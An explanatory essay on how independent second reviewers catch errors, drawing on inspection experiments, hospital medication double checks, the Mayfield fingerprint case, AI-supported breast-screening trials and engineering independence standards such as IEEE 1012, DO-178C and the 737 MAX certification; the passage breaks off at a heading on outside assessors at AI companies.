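In most reviews of AI output, the second person starts after the first has finished. Cymek summarises two 2022 experiments by Cymek and Manzey that tested this arrangement in chemical quality control. Participants again had other tasks to do. Neither checker loafed when the second could not see the first one's verdicts. Second checkers who could see the verdicts of a very reliable colleague checked much less and found fewer defects, and they did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

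Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants searched blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E among Fs. Moving the mouse sharpened one small patch at a time, so the computer could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. One image in ten contained an E.

The blinded experiment had 60 participants. People who knew that a partner would search the same images took as long and covered as much of each image as people working alone. Solo participants found 40% of the Es and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent solo searchers. The pairs also raised about twice as many false alarms.

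In the unblinded experiment, the second inspector saw marks supposedly left by a colleague. The marks were complete and correct for the first 240 images, then stopped for the last 80, which still contained nine Es. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds per image, first inspectors 8.9 and solo participants 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. First inspectors may have tried harder because they expected a colleague to see their marks.

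On the last 80 images, second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine Es, and solo participants found 3.2. Seeing a reliable colleague's marks therefore did no measurable harm, although with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result looks better than the one from 2022, perhaps because the participants had no other work to do. An editor at Bergens Tidende has plenty of other work besides looking at AI summaries that a reporter has already approved.

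The first checker can also be a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received images on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks covered every defect on the first 240 boards but left out five on the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

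Both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered roughly 90% of it and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what they uncovered. An institution that measured only the time its reviewers spent would miss such a change.

The low-prevalence effect, rather than social loafing, could account for the difference. By the time they reached the last 80 boards, the solo students had found dozens of defects, while the students in the robot group had found no unmarked defects because there were none. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears, because the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

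### Double checks of medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original prescription and the medicine, without hearing the first nurse's answer. If the dose depends on a child's weight, both nurses calculate it separately before comparing results. The check is primed if the first nurse says, "I make it 5 millilitres, do you agree?" The second nurse then has an answer to confirm, and may overlook a misplaced decimal point that a fresh calculation would have exposed.

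Nurses in one Australian children's hospital almost never did independent checks. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study, first published online in 2020, in which observers followed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses, but the observers saw only 36 such checks, or 1%. For another 92.5%, one nurse shared information with the other that could influence the check.

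Mandatory double checks made no measurable difference in that hospital. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one, counting every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. This is good evidence about the checks nurses performed, but the 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independent checking works. Where double checks were optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. Nurses may be good at judging when they need help, or the more careful ones may ask for it more often.

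Earlier research had not settled the question either. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. Of the 13 studies, none examined whether double checks reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones.

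Simulations with planted errors show that double checks can help. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), emergency and critical care nurses treated a simulated patient. According to ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, pairs of nurses caught the wrong vial every time, while nurses checking alone caught it 54% of the time. Pairs caught a dosing error only 33% of the time, compared with 9% for nurses checking alone.

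Westbrook describes another simulation trial, published in 2026, in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked under both single-checking and independent double-checking. Pairs caught 78% of the planted errors, compared with 66% for single checks. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs, but that figure appears to compare a nurse's performance as the first of two checkers with the same nurse's performance alone.

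Two nurses who each caught 66% of errors, and missed them independently, would together catch about 89%. The trial's pairs achieved roughly half of that gain, and the benefit depended heavily on experience:

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Expected if two such nurses missed errors independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
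| More experienced | 63% | 83% | 86% |

The drop among less experienced nurses was not statistically significant, but they did not get the improvement that a second checker should bring. They also showed the most social loafing. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Some may have expected a more experienced colleague to catch what they missed, though the figures do not show why they did worse.

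Ward conditions may make an independent check impractical even where policy requires one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available second nurse all hindered checks. Norman argues more generally that the most dedicated workers will get round a safety rule if it stops them from doing their jobs. Reminders, training and barcode systems increased the number of double checks in some studies. But researchers often count a check as done if someone documented it, and the documentation reveals little about whether the check was independent.

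A double check may also cover very little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid administration, the typical participant carried out one of the seven items that a double check should include. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could have caught before the drug reached the patient, but none was caught. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but did not recognise it.

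Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. In one children's hospital, second checks took about 300 nursing hours a day. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (2024) supports Westbrook's proposal, because the unit reported no more medication errors with single checks than with double checks. However, people can report only the errors they notice, and a single check leaves one fewer nurse who might notice them.

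Reported errors are a poor guide in the other direction too. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that double-checked every drug. Units that did no double checks did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. If double checks explained the difference, the units without them should have been the most likely to report frequent errors. Units that have many errors, or report them more honestly, may be more likely to introduce special rules for high-risk drugs.

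### The Mayfield case and blind verification

Fingerprint examiners, like nurses, have confirmed a colleague's wrong answer. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI. The FBI's computer search produced 20 possible matches, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner decided that the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues who knew of that conclusion confirmed it.

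In April, the Spanish police told the FBI that their comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A fourth examiner, appointed by the court, then agreed that the print was Mayfield's. That same day, the Spanish police announced that they had matched it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised, and the US government later paid Mayfield $2 million.

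The Justice Department's inspector general found several causes of the error. The two men's prints were unusually similar, which is a risk when a computer searches millions of prints for the closest match. After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiners also began to find details in the blurred Madrid print that were not there. The colleagues who verified the match already knew the first examiner's answer, so their agreement added little evidence. Even an examiner who did not know that answer might have made the same mistake, because the prints were so similar.

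Forensic laboratories responded with blind verification, in which a second examiner compares the prints without knowing what the first concluded. Some also use sequential unmasking, which controls when examiners receive information. An examiner records the details visible in the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. A case manager who knows the whole file withholds anything the comparison does not require, such as a confession or a criminal record. The FBI now requires examiners to document their analysis of the crime-scene print first, and uses blind verification for some identifications.

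In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Only one examiner still called the prints a match. Three said they came from different people, and one could not decide. The test was very small and had no comparison group, but examiners rarely change their minds at this rate when they haven't been given a misleading story.

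A much larger test, published by Bradford Ulery and colleagues in 2011, supports blind verification more directly. When 169 examiners compared prints from different people, they made only six false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one, so a second, blinded examiner would probably have caught each of them. The examiners also wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches, and a second examiner would have caught most of those errors. Six false identifications are too few to show how often two blinded examiners would wrongly match the same pair of prints, as could have happened in the Mayfield case.

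### What each safeguard costs

Blinding stops the second reviewer from copying the first, but it requires the second reviewer to redo the whole job. In the 2026 trial, independent double checks took nurses about five minutes longer per set of medicines than single checks. Blinding can also fail if the choice of cases reveals the answer. If a laboratory sends only its matches for verification, the verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion before opening the file. Adding an equal number of cases in which the first examiner found no match would remove that clue but double the verifiers' work.

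If the second reviewer has to see the first one's verdict, their order matters. Cymek cites an experiment in which the second person to check a document spent less time and missed more errors when the first had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable. This favours putting the less experienced reviewer first, so that the more experienced one still has errors to find. This order also avoids asking junior staff to contradict a senior colleague, which Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to do. But it requires the institution's most experienced people to check everything.

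Individual feedback is easier to promise than to give. Someone has to know the right answers, either from planted errors or from mistakes discovered later, and keep a separate score for each reviewer that includes false alarms. Participants in the 2018 experiment improved because they expected feedback at the end. Reviewers who work together for years may need regular feedback to keep believing that anyone is checking their work.

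An institution can also avoid duplication by making each reviewer solely responsible for a different part of the output. With two reviewers, each then has twice as long for their part, and everyone knows who missed an error, but only one person looks for each error. Two reviewers who check the same output and each catch 70% of errors, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, together catch about 83%. To do as well with divided responsibility, each would have to use the extra time to raise their own catch rate from 70% to 83%.

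Dividing the work can also leave gaps between the parts. If one nurse is responsible for the dose and another for the patient's identity, both can do their jobs correctly and still give the patient a drug that reacts badly with another medicine. Someone also has to be responsible for checking the combination of medicines.

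## Double reading and arbitration in breast screening

Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. Cancer registries later record which women develop cancer, including those the radiologists cleared, so researchers can check whether the readings were right. Few other institutions that use a second reviewer get this kind of follow-up.

### From mammogram to recall

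BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two radiologists read each set of images separately and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If neither gives a score above 1, the woman gets a negative result. Otherwise, the radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting, consult a third if they can't agree, and either dismiss the case or recall the woman for further tests. In Germany a head radiologist always joins the consensus meeting, and some British units have a third reader arbitrate instead of holding one.

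The recall rate is the share of screened women the programme calls back. The detection rate is the number of cancers the programme finds per 1,000 women screened. A programme can find more cancers simply by recalling more women.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screening. The last column counts women who had cancer diagnosed in that time although the programme had not recalled them:

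| Radiologists who flagged the images | Women | Recalled | Cancers found at screening | Later cancers in women not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 437,096 | 0 | 0 | 735 |
| One | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 97 |
| Both | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 20 |

The recall rate was 4.1% and the detection rate was 6.2 per 1,000. In 23% of the 3,024 cancers found, one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal. If the two were equally good on average, a programme with a single reader would have missed roughly 350 cancers.

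### What interval cancers reveal

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some are fast-growing tumours that were not visible at the time of screening, while others were visible but the readers missed them. Martiniussen and colleagues cite research in which specialists who knew a woman had developed cancer reviewed her earlier images and found signs of it in 20% to 25% of cases. Hindsight makes such signs easier to see, so a careful reader would probably have caught fewer.

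A programme can use interval cancers to estimate its catch rate, which screening researchers call sensitivity. The catch rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. The Norwegian programme had 911 interval cancers, including 59 in women it had recalled and then cleared, and an estimated catch rate of 77%. This estimate counts tumours that developed after screening as misses. It also leaves out slow-growing cancers that the readers missed but nobody noticed until the next screening.

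Without this follow-up, the Norwegian readers would have seemed to miss very few cancers. Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed errors from the overlap between two reviewers' lists. If each reader found half of the 697 cancers that only one reader flagged, this method would put the total at 3,076 cancers, with about 52 missed by both readers. But 735 women whom both readers had cleared developed interval cancers. If even a fifth of those cancers were visible on the earlier images, both readers missed about 147.

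### When arbitration discards a correct judgement

Arbitration exists because two readers raise more false alarms than one, but it can overrule a reader who saw something real. In Norway, consensus meetings dismissed 97 cases that only one of the two radiologists had flagged, and the women later had interval cancers. That is about one such dismissal for every seven cancers found after a flag from a single reader. The next screening found cancer in another 243 women whose cases had been dismissed in the same way.

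Not all of these judgements were correct. Martiniussen and colleagues matched flags to cancers by woman, so a radiologist might have flagged a harmless spot in one breast before a cancer appeared in the other. If the women whose flags were dismissed had developed interval cancers at the same rate as women whom neither reader flagged, about 45 would have had one anyway. The other 50 or so are a better estimate of how many the meetings might have caught, though women with suspicious-looking images may also be at higher risk of cancer.

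Recalling everyone either reader flagged would have raised the recall rate from 4.1% to 10.3%. Of the women whose cases the meetings dismissed, including those flagged by both readers, about one in 77 had cancer by the next screening. Among women recalled after a single flag, the figure was one in 13. The meetings therefore separated the cases fairly well. An institution reviewing AI text might prefer to act on every flag, because a needless second look at a document is a much smaller burden than a needless biopsy.

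Many audits of arbitration can't show whether arbitrators were wrong to overrule a reader who recommended recall. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reviewed 5,635 arbitrated cases from an English service, of which 27% led to recall and 128 were cancer. A Northern Irish unit recalled 312 of 815 women whose readers disagreed and found 40 cancers, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Both audits report cancers among the women whom arbitrators recalled, but not among those they did not recall.

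Unblinded reading can hide disagreements so that they never reach arbitration. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that British software lets second readers see the first reader's decision, and that European guidelines make no recommendation for or against blinding.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* identified only one study, by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, that directly compared blinded and unblinded second reading in a screening programme. Blinded reading caught 83.1% of cancers, against 75.5% for unblinded reading, and there were 1.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women instead of 2.1. It also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so no arbitrator could discard the extra flags. When the researchers had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively, blinded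 reading still found more cancers, at 6.8 per 1,000 women against 6.3, with a slightly lower recall rate. They did not test whether those differences could be due to chance.

### Where AI enters

Programmes have tried AI in several roles, which affect the radiologists' independence in different ways:

| What the AI does | What the radiologist knows before judging | Independent human judgement |
|---|---|---|
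| Acts as a third reader | Nothing from the AI | From two people |
| Replaces one of two readers | Nothing, if the software hides the AI's result | From one person |
| Sorts images into single or double reading | The AI's risk score, if the software shows it | None if the score is visible |
| Tags some images "normal" | Whether the images have the tag | None from a reader who sees the tags |
| Raises an alert after the reader clears the images | Nothing about the alert | The reader's first verdict |
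| Marks suspicious spots | Where the spots are, unless the reader must look first | Only if the reader commits to a verdict before seeing the marks |

These roles can be combined, and a visible score or tag can undo the independence that another part of the design protects.

### AI as another reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI system read every woman's images, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus meeting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the main results, from 2023, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, though people still decided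 at the consensus meeting which women to recall.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, later showed how the meetings treated each combination of flags:

| Who flagged the images | Cases | Share recalled | Cancers among women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 of 86 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 of 263 (3.4%) |
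| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 9 of 360 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 61 of 244 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 137 of 400 (34%) |

The radiologists flagged 18 cancers that the AI missed, and the AI flagged 19 that both radiologists missed. The radiologists' 18 are good evidence that people can catch an AI's misses when they read without its answer. Nine of those 18 were flagged by only one radiologist, so replacing one of the radiologists would probably have lost some of them.

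At the arbitration meetings, radiologists dismissed 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists trusted the AI less than each other, so arbitration may have discarded some of the AI's correct judgements. They also allow that the signs in those images may have been harder for people to see, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Interval cancers among the 1,800 women dismissed would be better evidence of whether many more should have been recalled than the 22% cancer rate among those recalled, because the radiologists presumably chose the most suspicious cases. The researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed.

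Screening programmes can also use AI after ordinary double reading. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, used it to send extra cases to arbitration, and estimated that this could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Both radiologists still make their own judgements, but this approach saves them no reading time.

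The case for replacing a reader with AI in Britain rests partly on a simulation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* studied 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. Google's AI caught 54% of cancers, against 44% for the first human reader, and flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. In the simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and found 17.7% more cancers. A real programme would find those additional cancers only if its arbitrators accepted the AI's flags, which the Swedish meetings seldom did when no radiologist agreed with the AI.

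### AI as a sorter

The strongest evidence that AI can improve a whole programme comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The AI gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they could also display marks around suspicious spots, but were told to read the images without the marks first.

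Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the comparison group. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765, and the AI group had 44% fewer readings.

The interval-cancer results followed in 2026. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to exclude an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI with far fewer human readings was not much worse than double reading, but doesn't establish that it reduced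 interval cancers.

The catch rate also rose, from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this increase is harder to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early raises the calculated catch rate whether it saves lives or leads to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is somewhat reassuring.

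The comparison group may also have been easier to beat than it sounds. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the group's second readers could see the first reader's assessment, as is normal in that region. Blinded double reading might have caught more cancers.

MASAI's designers deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores. They hoped high scores would make readers less likely to miss cancers and low scores would make them less likely to raise false alarms. This approach uses the low-prevalence effect, but it means that no radiologist in the AI group judged the images independently of the machine.

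### Tags and alerts

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read each woman's mammograms, and each could choose whether to use the AI software. The software tagged 57% of the examinations "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist cleared one of the images it rated most suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

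The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, though in some cases the second radiologist might have flagged the images anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

This safety net is a form of judgement-first review. A reader who sees no "normal" tag already knows that the AI did not clear the images, so the first verdict is not completely independent. But in 59% of the examinations in the AI group, only one radiologist used the software and the other could not see its results, so those women got at least one human judgement made without the AI.

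Overall, PRAIM's adjusted detection rates were 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at similar recall rates. The raw detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the raw recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI software for images tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. The team tested the adjustment in several ways, but PRAIM was an observational study, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Vara, which makes the AI software, employs some of the authors.

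### Whether radiologists catch the AI's misses

A screening programme can improve even if its readers never correct the AI. Suppose two radiologists working without AI would catch 75 of 100 cancers. If an AI flags 80 of them and a single radiologist accepts its result every time, the programme catches five more cancers with half the human readings, but the radiologist catches none of the 20 that the AI missed.

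Radiologists in MASAI rejected many of the AI's alarms. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk scores unless the alarm was obviously false, but recalled only 39% of them. Lång and colleagues argued that the AI had not introduced harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. This is evidence only about commission errors. Omission errors would show up as interval cancers in women with low scores, but the published totals combine those women with everyone else. Lång and colleagues also warned that radiologists might rely too much on the AI over time.

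Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found six cancers in these women, or about one for every 5,000 sets of images, which is roughly a year's reading for many radiologists. The count could be this low because the AI missed very few cancers or because the radiologists missed most of the cancers that the AI missed.

PRAIM gives a clearer hint of automation bias, though its figures are unadjusted and the numbers small. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal". In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI software, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI had also rated normal. At that rate, the AI group would have had about 36. Readers also spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 on those with neither a tag nor an alert. However, radiologists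 in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the women with normal ratings than radiologists in the comparison group did, which would be unlikely if they had been approving the images unread. Even if the tags led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts led to the diagnosis of 204.

A test on selected images gives more direct evidence that AI can lead radiologists to dismiss correct findings. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists examined 758 sets of images, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 84% of the cancers without AI and 78% with it, while their false alarms fell from 126 to 57. The AI alone flagged only 69% of the cancers, so using it moved the radiologists towards its pattern of few false alarms and more misses. Cancer is far rarer in real screening, and this experiment, like the one by Dratsch and colleagues,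 can't show how large the effect would be there.

Lång's team is running the AI on images from MASAI's comparison group to compare how radiologists read low-scoring images with and without seeing the score, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The comparison could show whether seeing the score affects how they read the images. The team is also checking which of the interval cancers were visible on the earlier images.

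Britain's EDITH trial has no results yet. It began in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* ("UK launches large trial of AI-assisted breast screening"), reports that at least one radiologist will still read every image, and the NHS will change its procedure only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current one. A programme could meet that standard even if its radiologists seldom catch the AI's misses. To learn whether this is happening, the researchers would need to count interval cancers among women whose images the AI had cleared, and compare them with those among similar women whose radiologists read without AI.

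## Independence from the producer in safety-critical engineering

Most of the radiologists in these screening trials did not work for the companies that made the AI. In engineering, the people who check a dangerous product often work for its maker or rely on the maker for money and information. Engineers have spent decades deciding how independent a reviewer needs to be from the maker, and their standards are useful for judging the outside assessors that AI companies began admitting in 2026.

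### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, sets three conditions for independence.

Reviewers have technical independence if they took no part in developing the product and work out for themselves what problem it has to solve. This helps keep them from adopting the developers' assumptions. They should also use their own test tools where they can, since a faulty tool shared with the developers could hide the same error from both groups.

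Such an assumption led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5, one number grew too large for the space the program allowed it. The main and backup computers ran the same software, so both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The official inquiry found that the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so nobody tested the software against it. The inquiry recommended including people from outside the project in reviews and asking them to examine the arguments rather than confirm that checks had taken place. Outside reviewers have not agreed to the project's assumptions beforehand, but they can still make the same mistakes as the developers, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same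 mistakes as one another while working separately.

Managerial independence means reviewers answer to an organisation outside both the development team and programme management. They choose what to examine and how, and they report findings without needing the developers' approval. Otherwise a producer can keep reviewers away from a problem or stop their warning from reaching anyone who could act on it.

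On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because of the cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it after a private discussion. The presidential commission on the accident found that the people who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' objections. The engineers worked for the producer, so they were not independent, but an outside reviewer's objections could also have failed to reach those people if they had to pass through the same managers.

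Financial independence means that someone other than the producer controls the review budget. A producer who controls it can end an unwelcome investigation by cutting its funding. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources, which let cost and schedule pressures influence safety decisions. The board did not show that this funding caused the accident, but it recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule.

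Few reviews meet all three conditions. IEEE 1012 calls those that do "classical" and describes several weaker forms. In one, reviewers work closely with the developers, who get feedback sooner but may pass on their assumptions. In another, called "embedded", the developer's own employees do the checking alongside their colleagues. AI companies use "embedded" to mean outside assessors who work on the company's premises.

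### More danger, more independence

Full independence is expensive, so engineering standards require more independence where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 requires the greatest reliability.

At level 1, an independent person may assess whether the system is safe. At level 2, the assessor may need to be an independent department, particularly if the design is new or complex or the company has little experience with similar ones. Level 3 requires at least an independent department, and an independent organisation under those same circumstances. Level 4 always requires an independent organisation, with separate management and resources.

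DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, increases the amount of work that needs an independent check:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

For verification, DO-178C generally requires only that someone other than the developer of an item check it. That person can work closely with the developer and report to the same manager. A level A program can therefore meet all 30 objectives that require independence without the managerial or financial independence that IEEE 1012 describes, and aviation relies on a regulator to provide that separation.

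Both standards also depend on an earlier judgement about how bad a failure would be. If the producer underestimates this, the product gets a less independent review, and the reviewers who might have corrected the mistake are never appointed.

### NASA's independent verification programme

NASA set up its independent verification and validation facility in West Virginia in 1993, after the Challenger commission and a later National Research Council report called for more independent checks. NASA's central safety office, rather than the projects under review, funds the programme. Its engineers examine requirements, designs, code and tests while a project is under way. They ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when something goes wrong. The last two questions lead them to consider things the specification may have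 left out.

The programme can check only the software it is given. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because ground software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the navigators expected newton-seconds. NASA's investigators could not tell whether anyone had independently verified that software.

There is less measured evidence for the value of such reviews than their reputation suggests. *A Practical Experience with Independent Verification and Validation* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1984) compared two NASA flight-dynamics projects that had independent verification with two similar earlier projects that did not. It found that independent verification had neither helped the development process nor improved the software. By contrast, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Independent Verification and Validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) described an experiment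 in which independent verification helped a development team find faults earlier and remove them faster.

Both studies were small. The 1984 one also predates the current programme and concerned medium-sized projects, where an outsider may have less to find. Neither measured a catch rate, and NASA's records of the problems its reviewers find do not show how many the developers would have found later anyway. NASA could learn more by planting errors in copies of its software and comparing what reviewers and developers catch.

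### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor caused a system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

The software did what its specification required, so verification alone would not have exposed the problem. The specification rested on the assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds. Boeing rated such an activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

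The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated about a third of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification plans early in the project and 79 of 91 by November 2016. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work across the company's aircraft, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

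Delegating certification work to Boeing might not have been fatal if the FAA had known what it was delegating. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the system to lower speeds and gave it about four times as much control over the angle of the tail. The inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of regulators found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other.

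A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld more direct evidence. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the FAA itself did not. Boeing also had a reason to play down the system, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training.

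The committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the responding employees who were authorised to act for the regulator, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that many of these employees did not feel independent of Boeing, but not that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf, and must provide these employees with FAA advisers. The agency may not delegate decisions about certain new safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind those features, including assumptions about pilots. Manufacturers must disclose more about such systems and face penalties for interfering with employees who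 act for the FAA.

The reforms made these employees more independent, but they still work for Boeing. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing had reorganised their management in a way that made retaliation less likely. Managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that determined who would be laid off first. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority to use such employees for three years from June 2025. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some individual MAX aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019. Boeing and the FAA then issued them in alternate weeks, so the FAA could compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

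### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

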